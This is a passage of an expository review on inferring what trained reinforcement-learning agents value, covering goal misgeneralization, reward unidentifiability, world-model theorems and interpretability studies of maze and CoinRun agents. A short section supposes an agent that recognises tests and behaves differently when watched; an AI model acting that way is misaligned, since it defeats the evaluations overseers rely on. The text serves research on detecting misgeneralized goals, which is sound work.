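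The method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of clear contests when "neither" counted as an outcome, but in 79.03 per cent when the researchers removed "neither" and rescaled the other two outcomes. Rescaling probably brings in pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object, so a few episodes decided the winner.

### A dish in six channels

If two objects always appear together in training, the reward is the same for both, so something else must determine which one the agent follows when they are separated. The agent's preference for one object therefore does not by itself show that training made it value that object.

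Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that the way an object is encoded can decide which object an agent goes to. Their agent is a mouse in a maze that earns a reward for reaching cheese. In most training levels the cheese lies on a dish, but in the test the two are apart. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first never gets the cheese. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, or channels, each marking where one kind of thing is. The cheese has one channel, while the researchers gave the dish between one channel and several identical ones, using six in their main experiments.

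When the dish had a single channel, agents were fairly good at going for the cheese, even if few training levels separated the cheese from the dish. Giving the dish extra channels made agents trained in the ordinary way much more likely to go for it, although the extra channels added no information and did not change the reward. Agents trained with regret-based methods were largely unaffected.

A simple linear network shows why copies could matter. Identical channels receive the same weight change at every training step. If all the weights start at zero and the cheese is always on the dish, the dish's six channels end up with six times the total weight of the cheese's single channel and account for 6/7 of the response.

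*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) traces the preference for yellow gems over red lines to a similar cause. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the rewarded object through one colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. A screen makes yellow from red and green light, so an agent that looks for green, for example, will find it in a yellow gem but not in a red line, and will appear to prefer colour to shape without having compared the two.

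### Preferring an object or merely noticing it

Coherent scores do not rule out this kind of explanation, because ease of detection also puts objects in a consistent order. Suppose an agent has no preferences. It always notices object A, notices B half the time and C a quarter of the time, independently. Given two objects, it goes to the one it notices, picks at random if it notices both, and reaches neither if it notices neither. The table compares its choices, excluding episodes in which it reaches neither object, with those of an agent whose scores for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1.

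| Contest | Agent with scores 1, 0 and −1 | Agent that only differs in what it notices |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| B over C | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| A over C | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With 100 episodes for each pair, an experimenter could not tell these agents apart. The second agent's choices would also look coherent, because scores of about 1.10, 0 and −0.85 reproduce all three of its probabilities.

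Their result for black may be a real case, because the maze walls are also black and a black object could be hard to pick out. Agents trained on black objects learned to rely on shape, as one would expect if the colour gave them little help. Repeating the training with walls of another colour would show whether black is a weak feature in itself or only against black walls.

The persistence of early goals is harder to explain by visibility. Blue objects look the same on the screen to every agent, yet agents with blue in their first goal valued blue much more than agents trained identically except without blue in that goal. However, the early training may have made the network better at detecting blue rather than made it value blue more. Examining the network itself, as researchers have done with maze and CoinRun agents, could help separate these possibilities.

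To check whether an agent detects an object, an experimenter can remove it from the frame and see whether the agent's action probabilities change. If removing a black ring changes them, the agent has noticed the ring, and its decision to go elsewhere is better evidence of a preference. If nothing changes, the agent may have missed the ring or may be indifferent to it. The experimenter can then redraw the ring more conspicuously and repeat the choice. If the agent's ranking of the objects changes with their brightness or size while their colours and shapes stay the same, the ranking depends at least partly on visibility.

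Distance needs a different control. Brown and Young placed the agent and the objects at random, so no object was systematically closer to the agent. But random placement also makes preferences look weaker, just as differences in rating hid part of the effect of price in the shopping experiments. If an agent prefers A to B by 1 unit of score, being nearer adds 2 units to an object's score, and each object is nearer half the time, the agent's choices suggest a score difference of only 0.45.

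It is more informative to record the distances and include them in the model:

P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B − k(d_A − d_B))

Here d is the number of steps to each object and k is the amount each step subtracts from an object's value. If k is 0.2, five extra steps offset a 1-unit advantage in value. An agent that regularly walks past a nearer object it is known to have noticed gives much stronger evidence of pursuing a goal than one that takes whatever is close.

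In a small maze, an agent that wanders for 200 steps may touch an object it isn't looking for. To estimate how often this happens, the experimenter can use a baseline like the invisible coin, marking an empty square in the records without drawing anything there and counting how often the agent crosses it. Accidental contact is probably not a serious problem for the strongest preferences Brown and Young reported, because their agents' average scores were negative. If wandering often led to contact, most objects would have scored higher.

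None of these controls shows whether a preference comes from the training procedure or from one training run. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several random seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, using far more agents, found that changing only the seed could change the preference between colour and shape, and that some agents were outliers. Brown and Young trained each agent with one seed. They argue that the many related training histories serve a similar purpose to multiple seeds. This is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but not for individual cases such as the agent trained on red diamonds.

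The best way to test the effect of encoding is to swap the objects' encodings and train again. If agents follow whichever of the dish and the cheese has six channels, the number of channels decides the preference. New objects can show which feature an already trained agent responds to. An agent that detects yellow through the green channel should also go to a green object of an unfamiliar shape. If it does, "yellow objects" is too narrow a description of what it goes for.

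## Why the same responses can come from different objectives

Moving the coin in CoinRun distinguished between two possible goals because each would lead the agent along a different path. More generally, a test can favor one objective over another only if the two would produce different responses.

Suppose a customer's doorstep has a sensor that reads "delivered" when a parcel arrives. One delivery robot, the parcel robot, values delivered parcels. Another, the sensor robot, values the reading. An experimenter has one of the two and considers both equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each test on the odds:

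new odds = old odds × P(response | parcel robot) / P(response | sensor robot)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. While the sensor works, both robots bring the parcel to the door with the same probability, so the ratio is 1. Each such test multiplies the odds by 1, so they are still even after a thousand tests.

The experimenter then jams the sensor so that it reads "delivered" while the parcel is still on board. Suppose the parcel robot carries on to the door with probability 0.9 and the sensor robot with probability 0.1. If the robot carries on, the ratio is 9, and this single test moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of the parcel robot.

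These odds cover only the objectives the experimenter thought of. A route robot, which drives its usual route whatever the sensor reads, might also carry on with probability 0.9. If all three robots were equally likely at the start, the parcel robot and the route robot would now each have a probability of 47 per cent, and the sensor robot 5 per cent.

The probabilities also depend on what the robot knows. If the parcel robot cannot see its own cargo and trusts the sensor, it will stop as often as the sensor robot does, so jamming the sensor will not distinguish the two.

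### Rewards that lead to the same choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and found that there are usually a great many. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. In an environment with known rules, a policy π is optimal for the rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

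(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for arriving in each state. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the return from each state if the agent follows the policy. The inequality therefore requires the policy's next move to be, on average, at least as good as any other.

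A reward of 0 in every state fits any observed policy, because every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the agent's actual reward function could still be another that fits the policy.

Some alternative objectives differ only in their units. In Amin and Singh's example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states lead to the same choices in every environment, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first list into the second.

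A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which researchers use to guide a learning agent with extra rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it never changes which policies are optimal:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The potential Φ gives each state a number, which is 0 in states that end the episode and can be anything in other states. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless one knows more about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies is a change of units, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

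Suppose a robot can go from its depot through a corridor to the customer's door, or visit a loading bay first. It gets a reward of 10 at the door, and γ is 0.9. The potential is 2 at the depot, 8 in the loading bay, 5 in the corridor and 0 at the door.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to corridor | 0 | 2.5 |
| Depot to loading bay | 0 | 5.2 |
| Staying in the loading bay | 0 | −0.8 |
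| Loading bay to corridor | 0 | −3.5 |
| Corridor to door | 10 | 5 |

With the original rewards, the direct route has a return of 9, the detour 8.1, and staying in the loading bay forever 0. With the shaped rewards, the returns are 7, 6.1 and −2. Each is lower by 2, the potential of the depot, because the later potentials cancel out. The direct route is best either way, although a reader of the shaped rewards might think the robot's goal is to visit the loading bay.

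Shaping does change value estimates. If an experimenter moves the robot from the depot to the loading bay, an accurate estimate of the original return stays at 9, while an accurate estimate of the shaped return falls from 7 to 1. A summary based on value estimates could therefore make two agents look very different even though they always make the same choices.

### When the ambiguity matters

Whether an ambiguity is harmful depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put this as a condition. Let f(R) be the data that an agent with reward R would produce, and g(R) the answer to the experimenter's question. The data are sufficient if

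f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. If the question is which route the robot should take, for instance, it doesn't matter that the data cannot separate the original rewards from the shaped ones.

Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about an agent's objective. An agent that always acts optimally reveals which action is best but not by how much. An agent that makes mistakes can also reveal the size of the difference. If it picks actions with softmax probabilities based on their long-term value, how often it picks each action shows how much better one is than another.

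Even these frequencies leave the objective ambiguous in two ways. The first comes from reward shaping, and the second from actions with uncertain results, where only the average reward over the possible results affects the agent's choice.

Suppose a chute sends half of all parcels to the customer's box and half to a rubbish bin. One robot gets a reward of 10 when a parcel reaches the box and 0 when it reaches the bin, and a second robot gets the reverse. The chute's expected reward is 5 for both robots, so both use it when the alternative gives 3. Then an engineer repairs the chute, and 90 per cent of parcels reach the box. The expected reward is now 9 for the first robot and 1 for the second, so the second stops using the chute.

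Objectives that produce the same responses can differ most in how they value results that never occur in the tests. If the sensor works, the robot never gets a "delivered" reading while the parcel is still on board, so we can't infer anything from its behaviour about how much it would value that situation.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose an experimenter infers the reward in one environment, but the agent will work in another, where some actions have different probabilities of leading to each result. For any average rewards assigned to those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces those averages and still fits the original data perfectly. The proof requires rewards that may depend on an action's result, as in the chute example.

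### Goals and the quality of planning

So far, the experimenter has known how well the agent plans. Whether the original and shaped rewards are equivalent depends on how well it plans. Under the shaped rewards, a greedy robot, which takes whichever action has the largest immediate reward, would enter the loading bay for a reward of 5.2 and then stay there, since the reward is −0.8 for staying and −3.5 for leaving.

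Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat planning as a second unknown. They write the policy as

π = p(R)

where the planner p turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skills and biases. They were concerned with inferring what people want, but the mathematics applies to any policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two, if only one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

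Reversing both the planner p and the reward function R also leaves the policy unchanged. The reversed planner, −p, treats rewards as penalties and penalties as rewards, so applying it to −R gives the same policy as applying p to R. A robot that delivers every parcel could be a good planner with a reward for deliveries, or a perfectly bad planner with a penalty for them that always chooses the option with the lowest reward. Testing the robot in more environments can't show which description is right, because both predict the same behaviour in all of them.

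It might seem reasonable to choose the simpler description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the two descriptions of the robot are about equally simple. The simplest possible descriptions include some that are useless:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
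| Ignores the reward and produces the observed policy | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |

Any correct description must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these descriptions contain almost nothing else. A realistic account of a person would also have to specify the strength of each bias, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this last claim a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. Their other results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any description short.

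They conclude that inferring a goal requires assumptions about what agents tend to want or what counts as sensible planning, and that these assumptions cannot come from behaviour alone. For a trained agent, the experimenter can also consider how it was trained. Rewarding deliveries seems unlikely to produce a robot that delivers parcels by systematically defeating its own goals. But knowing the training doesn't help distinguish the parcel robot from the sensor robot, because both earned the same reward throughout training.

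A robot that always takes a slow corridor may prefer it or may have failed to find a faster one. An experimenter who already knows the robot's whole policy and only wants to predict its behavior does not need to distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters when someone improves the planner. If the robot changes route when it gets more time to plan, poor planning is the better explanation, provided the extra time has not also changed its goals.

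### What varied environments can identify

Most early research inferred rewards from a single fixed environment, as *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. Amin and Singh instead let the experimenter choose a series of environments and watch the same agent in each.

In one maze, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. Moving the walls can show that y is rewarding too. In another maze, the agent goes to y, four steps away, instead of x, eleven steps away. If it stays at whichever square it reaches and collects the reward at every step, the reward at y must be at least γ⁷ times the reward at x, where γ is the agent's discount factor. This minimum is 21 per cent of the reward at x if γ is 0.8, but 93 per cent if γ is 0.99, so the experimenter also needs to know how much the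 agent discounts later rewards.

Amin and Singh show how far this can go if the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which has the higher reward. Repeat with the winners until one state is left, then find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the agent either stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
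3. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the reward is then 1 − α.

Each experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 64 states, finding the best and worst states takes six experiments each. Seven more, each halving the range of possible values for α, determine every other reward to within 0.01.

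This determines the rewards except for their units and the case in which every state has the same reward. Shaping adds no ambiguity here because Amin and Singh consider only rewards that depend on the state reached, and a shaped reward usually depends on the previous state too.

In a more realistic simulation, the experimenter could only add or remove walls in a 10 by 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. When Amin and Singh used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5, even with their best method. For cases like this, they propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this rules out nearly as many as the best strategy, using at most a logarithmic factor more mazes.

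Changing the agent's discount factor, which sets how much it values future reward, can also help distinguish objectives. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that trade some reward for more varied behaviour. It shows that data from two discount factors, or from sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

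Testing a second discount factor can reveal that the two robots have different rewards. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while the rewards in the table stay the same, the robot with the original rewards still drives straight to the door. The robot with the shaped rewards now enters the loading bay and stays there, because doing so is worth 4.9, compared with 4.0 for the direct route.

These results require the agent to act optimally, or with a known kind of randomness, in every environment, and to keep the same reward. Trained networks often fail the first condition, as the altered Atari games showed. A robot that gets lost in a new building might appear to value the place where it got stuck.

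A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the sensor robot recognises a jammed sensor as a test 80 per cent of the time, and behaves like the parcel robot when it does. It then carries on to the door with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 0.9/0.74, or about 1.2, so seeing a robot carry on is very little evidence of what it values.

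### What competence implies about a world model

An agent that copes with many unfamiliar situations must have learned something about how its environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this for agents that adapt to changes in their environment. The agent's decisions after many such changes are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success, or an exact model if the decisions are optimal.

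The proof works by finding the point at which a change in the environment reverses the agent's decision. Suppose a robot can fetch a trolley before collecting a parcel. If it fetches the trolley, it gains 1 when the parcel is heavy and loses 1 when the parcel is light. If it doesn't, it gets 0. The experimenter replaces a share q of the parcels with light ones and tells the robot q. If a fraction h of the original parcels are heavy, the robot should fetch the trolley only when (1 − q)h is more than one half. If it stops fetching the trolley at q = 0.375, it is acting as though h were 0.8.

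The theorem assumes that the agent makes a single decision, which does not alter the environment, and that the right decision depends on the state of the environment. It also requires the agent's decisions to be near-optimal across a very large set of changes, and it can fail for a few finely balanced environments. Most importantly here, it assumes that the experimenter already knows what the agent is trying to maximise.

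Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that act repeatedly and can pursue many different goals. The agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as reaching several states in a particular order. Suppose that, for every goal with up to n stages, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition in the environment, with an error of at most

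√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 stages and 0.07 for goals with 101.

To extract the probabilities, the experimenter gives the agent a choice between two goals and sees which one it pursues. For example, before pushing a door 100 times, a robot might have to choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. A competent robot chooses the more likely outcome, so the value of k at which it switches is close to 100 times the probability that a push opens the door.

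The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules must not change. The agent must see the full state, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of the state. The goals must have multiple stages, because an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state without its policy containing any information about the probabilities.

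Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A world model predicts what will happen after each action, while an objective ranks the results. The parcel robot and the sensor robot could have identical models, including the fact that the sensor sometimes jams, and use them to pursue different objectives. Richens and colleagues point out that planning combines a model with a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning combines a policy with a model to find a goal. Their method combines a policy with a goal to find a model, so it cannot also be used to find the goal.

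Knowing what an agent has learned about the world can still make a test of its objective more informative. If the robot's success at other tasks depends on knowing that the sensor jams, then trust in the reading is a less likely explanation for why it stops at a jammed sensor. The robot may still trust the reading, because the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the robot uses it when deciding whether to stop.

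### Agents without a single objective

The route robot may have no objective at all. It could follow a few rules tied to cues, such as driving along the corridor until it sees a doormat and then putting the parcel down. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores its reward is a formal version of such an agent.

One can always describe this behaviour as the pursuit of a goal, for instance by giving the robot a reward of 1 for whatever it does. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that theorems that derive a utility function from an agent's choices may do so even for an agent that acts completely at random. Finding an objective that fits the behaviour is therefore not evidence that the agent has one. To be evidence, the objective has to predict behaviour in new situations better than a list of rules does.

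The two accounts predict different behaviour if the experimenter blocks the corridor. The parcel robot should look for another way to the customer, while the route robot has no rule for this and will probably stop. If the experimenter moves the doormat to the neighbour's house, the route robot should leave the parcel there.

Experiments give some support to both views. In CoinRun, the agents' movements and value estimates pointed to different goals, which looks more like several learned responses than one objective. But a single ranking of objects predicted most of the clear choices that Brown and Young's agents made. Learned responses can be stable enough to produce such a ranking, so both views may be partly right.

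An experimenter who compares only single objectives can become very confident in the wrong answer. Suppose a robot checks its cargo with a camera in good light and relies on the sensor in dim light. It carries on past a jammed sensor with probability 0.9 in good light and 0.1 in dim light, and 70 of 100 tests take place in good light. On average, it will carry on in 66 tests and stop in 34. Each time it carries on, the odds in favour of the parcel robot are multiplied by 9, and each time it stops they are divided by 9. With those results, the final odds are 9³² to 1, or more than 10³⁰ to 1.

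A real parcel robot would have carried on in about 90 of the 100 tests, but this one did so in about 66, so neither objective fits the results. Comparing the predicted and observed totals would reveal the mismatch. Sorting the tests by lighting would show its cause, since the robot carried on in about 63 of the 70 tests in good light and about 3 of the 30 in dim light.

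## Checking responses against the network's internals

An experimenter who suspects that a robot switches between its camera and its sensor can sort the tests by lighting and can also look inside the robot's network. A network computes its output in layers, and the numbers each layer passes on are called activations. In an image-processing network, these numbers usually form a stack of grids called channels, each marking where some pattern occurs in the image.

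The experimenter can read activations or change them. Reading them can show that the network holds certain information partway through its calculation, and changing them tests whether later layers use it. These methods help with questions that the agent's responses leave open, such as whether an agent that walks past an object failed to detect it or detected it and went elsewhere.

### Coins and buzzsaws in CoinRun

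In 2020, researchers analysed an agent they had trained for about 2 billion steps on CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level. The network had no memory and received one small image at a time. The only reward was a fixed bonus for getting the coin, so the agent's value estimate was roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level.

The researchers used integrated gradients to trace this estimate back to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which detect patterns at each position in an image. They started from a layer in which every activation was 0. They then grouped channels that tended to contribute together and labelled each group by looking at the pieces of the game that activated it most. Some groups responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

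The groups explained some odd changes in the value estimate. It once rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw.

To test their labels, the researchers edited the weights so that the next layer could no longer receive one group's signal. If z is the list of channel activations at one position and v is the pattern that signals a buzzsaw, the next layer now received

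z′ = z − [(z · v)/‖v‖²]v

For example, if z = (5, 3) and v = (1, 1), then z · v is 8 and ‖v‖² is 2, so z′ = (5, 3) − (4, 4) = (1, −1). The edit removes only the part of z that lies along v. The table shows how often each network failed a level by hitting each obstacle, over 10,000 levels.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
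| Buzzsaw signal removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy signal removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly affected the obstacle named in its label. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn around.

The researchers also tested the original network on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws, and it hit a buzzsaw in 32.20 per cent of levels. The edit caused only about 39 per cent as many extra collisions as invisibility did, so the network probably has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which an experimenter who looked only at the labelled channels would have missed.

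The analysis provides less evidence about whether the agent wants coins. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. In the researchers' example, the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Tracing the estimate to its sources can help distinguish these cases, but the estimate is a prediction. The agent's movements may depend on something else, as they did when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

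Clear labels also depended on varied training. The researchers varied the number of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two of the researchers then judged how many of each agent's channel groups made sense. On average, they accepted 20 per cent of the groups in agents trained on 100 levels and 84 per cent in agents trained on 100,000. These figures are only illustrative, because the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen and they stopped once the trend seemed clear.

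### What drew a maze agent to the cheese

In 2023, another group examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the upper right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed towards the upper right.

To find what predicted the agent's choice, the analysts fitted a logistic regression to runs in 8,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The regression models the logit of the probability that the agent reaches the cheese as a weighted sum of factors. Four factors were useful for predicting the choice.

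| Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the upper right corner | −2.786 |
| Number of steps from the fork to the cheese | −1.084 |
| Straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese | −0.623 |
| Straight-line distance from the fork to the 5 by 5 training region | 1.326 |

In 2,000 further mazes, the model predicted correctly 83.3 per cent of the time whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 69.1 per cent of the time.

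If the agent planned purely to reach the cheese quickly, its choices would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance through walls. They depended on both, and cheese far from its usual place attracted the agent less. The coefficient for this last factor has the opposite sign from what the analysts expected, and the sign reverses when the factor is the only one in the statistical model. The distances are substantially correlated, so the individual coefficients are hard to interpret.

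The analysts then recorded one layer's activations with the cheese in the maze and again without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. They measured it with the agent at its starting square, then subtracted it at every step as the agent moved. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random changes of a similar size made the agent's movements somewhat incoherent instead.

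Two further tests suggest that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at a particular location rather than removing a desire for it. Adding the vector had almost no effect, although more desire should have made the agent go for the cheese more often. A vector from one maze also generally failed in another unless the cheese was in nearly the same place. A large change in an agent's choices can therefore come from a change in what it detects, which makes it harder to infer its preferences from its behavior.

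Eleven of the layer's 128 channels visibly tracked the cheese. In one of them, the activation at the cheese's position was normally about 0.6. When the analysts set a single activation elsewhere in this channel to 5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked reliably in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere.

To check that the eleven channels carried only the cheese's position, the analysts replaced their activations with those from a different maze. If the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement should hardly matter.

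| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The figures are average changes in action probabilities across 30 mazes. The cheese's position made a difference only for the channels that track it, and that difference was small, weaker than one of the analysts had expected. The average covers every square in the maze, so it could hide large changes at a few forks.

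### Probes for goals

Researchers have also looked for goals directly in an agent with about 5 million weights, which they trained on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. In the game, the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The researchers then trained linear probes, which predict something from a weighted sum of the network's activations, to identify the goals the agent might be pursuing at each moment.

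The probes were accurate, but probes given the raw observation instead of the activations did just as well. The agent's next step is often obvious from what it can see and what it is carrying, so high accuracy alone was no evidence that the network had worked out a goal. Adding the directions the probes found to the agent's activations also did not make it pursue other goals.

The researchers concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The comparison with the raw observation cannot establish this alone, because if a probe on the observation is right 95 per cent of the time, a probe on a network that represents its goal perfectly can do at most 5 percentage points better. A more informative test would use moments when the agent has different goals but receives the same observation, perhaps because of earlier events, which this agent can remember. The failure to redirect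 the agent is better evidence, though the probes may have found directions that the network does not use and missed others that it does.

The researchers had more success with weights. They trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one for hunting cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. The researchers suggest that these weights strengthen reflexes tied to particular goals rather than redirect a general planner. But the transplanted weights came from the extra training, so the experiment does not show that the original agent already had those goals.

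### One set of channels for several objects

In the maze game Heist, an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and then takes a gem. Researchers who trained an agent on this game wanted to know how its network distinguishes the current target from later ones.

The researchers placed the agent at the foot of a T-shaped maze and let it walk to an object. At every step, they recorded the network's activations four times, with a different object at the end of the path each time. The agent's position and the walls were the same in all four recordings, so only the object differed.

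The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. As the agent walked, a channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way whichever object lay ahead, with correlations averaging 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next.

If the activation level identifies the target, then adding a constant to every activation in a layer might change the target. A test of this used a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. The unaltered agent went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs, although it could have gone straight to the gem. Adding 4.8 sent it to the green key in 94 per cent of runs, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 per cent. The altered agent could still find its way through the maze.

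In the recordings, strongly negative activations mark areas that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards 0 when it collects the object there. One channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a constant therefore produces activations like those later in the game, when the blue key has gone and the green one is next, which may explain its effect. The researchers are less sure why subtracting a constant favours the red key.

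They then set the activations to 0 in three arms of the maze, and the agent always went to the remaining arm. It did the same after they shuffled the objects, so the signal seems to mark a place as worth visiting, whatever is there. This second test is stronger evidence of how the network normally works, because 0 is within the activations' normal range, whereas many of the researchers' other edits used values that almost never occur in play. Most of the results come from a single agent at one stage of its training.

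### Susceptibilities

In all these experiments, researchers edit a trained network and measure what the agent does. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, instead perturb the distribution of starting states. They measure how this changes a statistic averaged over many networks with weights close to the trained ones, not how it changes the agent's actions.

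The calculation has four parts:

1. Let G(w) be the regret of a network with weights w, measured in average return.
2. Give each nearby network a weight proportional to exp(−nβG(w)), multiplied by a prior, so that networks with low regret count for more. The number nβ sets how sharply the weight falls as regret rises.
3. Choose a component C, such as one layer, and let O_C be the extra regret from changing only the weights in C.
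4. Move a small share h of episodes to a chosen starting state s, and find how quickly the average of O_C changes.

The susceptibility of component C to state s is

χ_C(s) = (1/nβ) × ∂E_h[O_C]/∂h, at h = 0

where E_h is the average over nearby networks when the share h of episodes has moved. A positive value means that starting in s more often would make C more complex, in the sense that fewer nearby weights would work as well. A negative value means the opposite. In practice, Elliott and colleagues estimate the susceptibility from a covariance across sampled networks, so they do not need to retrain the agent for every state.

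A network with a single weight shows how this statistic can change while the agent acts as before. Suppose training has set the weight to 0, the regret at weight w is ½w², and nβ is 100. If we ignore the prior, nearby weights have a variance of 1/100, and the average of ½w² is 0.005. Now suppose the regret in state s is w², twice the overall figure. Moving 10 per cent of episodes to s makes the total regret 0.9 × ½w² + 0.1 × w² = 0.55w². The best weight is still 0, but the variance falls to 1/110 and the average of ½w² falls to about 0.0045, so the susceptibility is negative.

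Elliott and colleagues applied the method to a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In their main experiments, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Training usually passed through three phases. The mouse first moved up or left at random, whatever it saw. It then went to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese, wherever that was.

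Early in the third phase, the starting states formed two clusters. One contained states with the mouse below or to the right of the cheese, where heading for the corner had already worked, and the other contained states that needed new behaviour. The researchers suggest that the network handled the first group with a simpler routine left over from the second phase.

As the third phase went on, the clusters began to merge. Across ten training runs, the standard deviation of the susceptibilities fell from 0.0119 to 0.0022 on average, while the policy stayed nearly fixed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network gradually simplifying how it carries out the same policy.

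Part of the decline may occur because the agent becomes more certain of its actions, even if the network processes the grid as before. Once the agent is almost certain, a wider gap between the logits barely changes the action probabilities, but the slope of those probabilities with respect to the gap keeps falling, by a factor of about 150 between a gap of 5 and one of 10. Small changes to the weights then have much less effect on regret. Recording the logits through the third phase would show how much this contributes to the decline.

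To check that the clusters reflected something real, the researchers steered the network's activations. They recorded a layer's activations before and after moving the cheese to the mirror-image position on the other side of the mouse. They then added increasing amounts of the difference to the original activations until the preferred action no longer led towards the cheese. If the network used a more specialised routine for some directions, those directions should be harder to steer away from.

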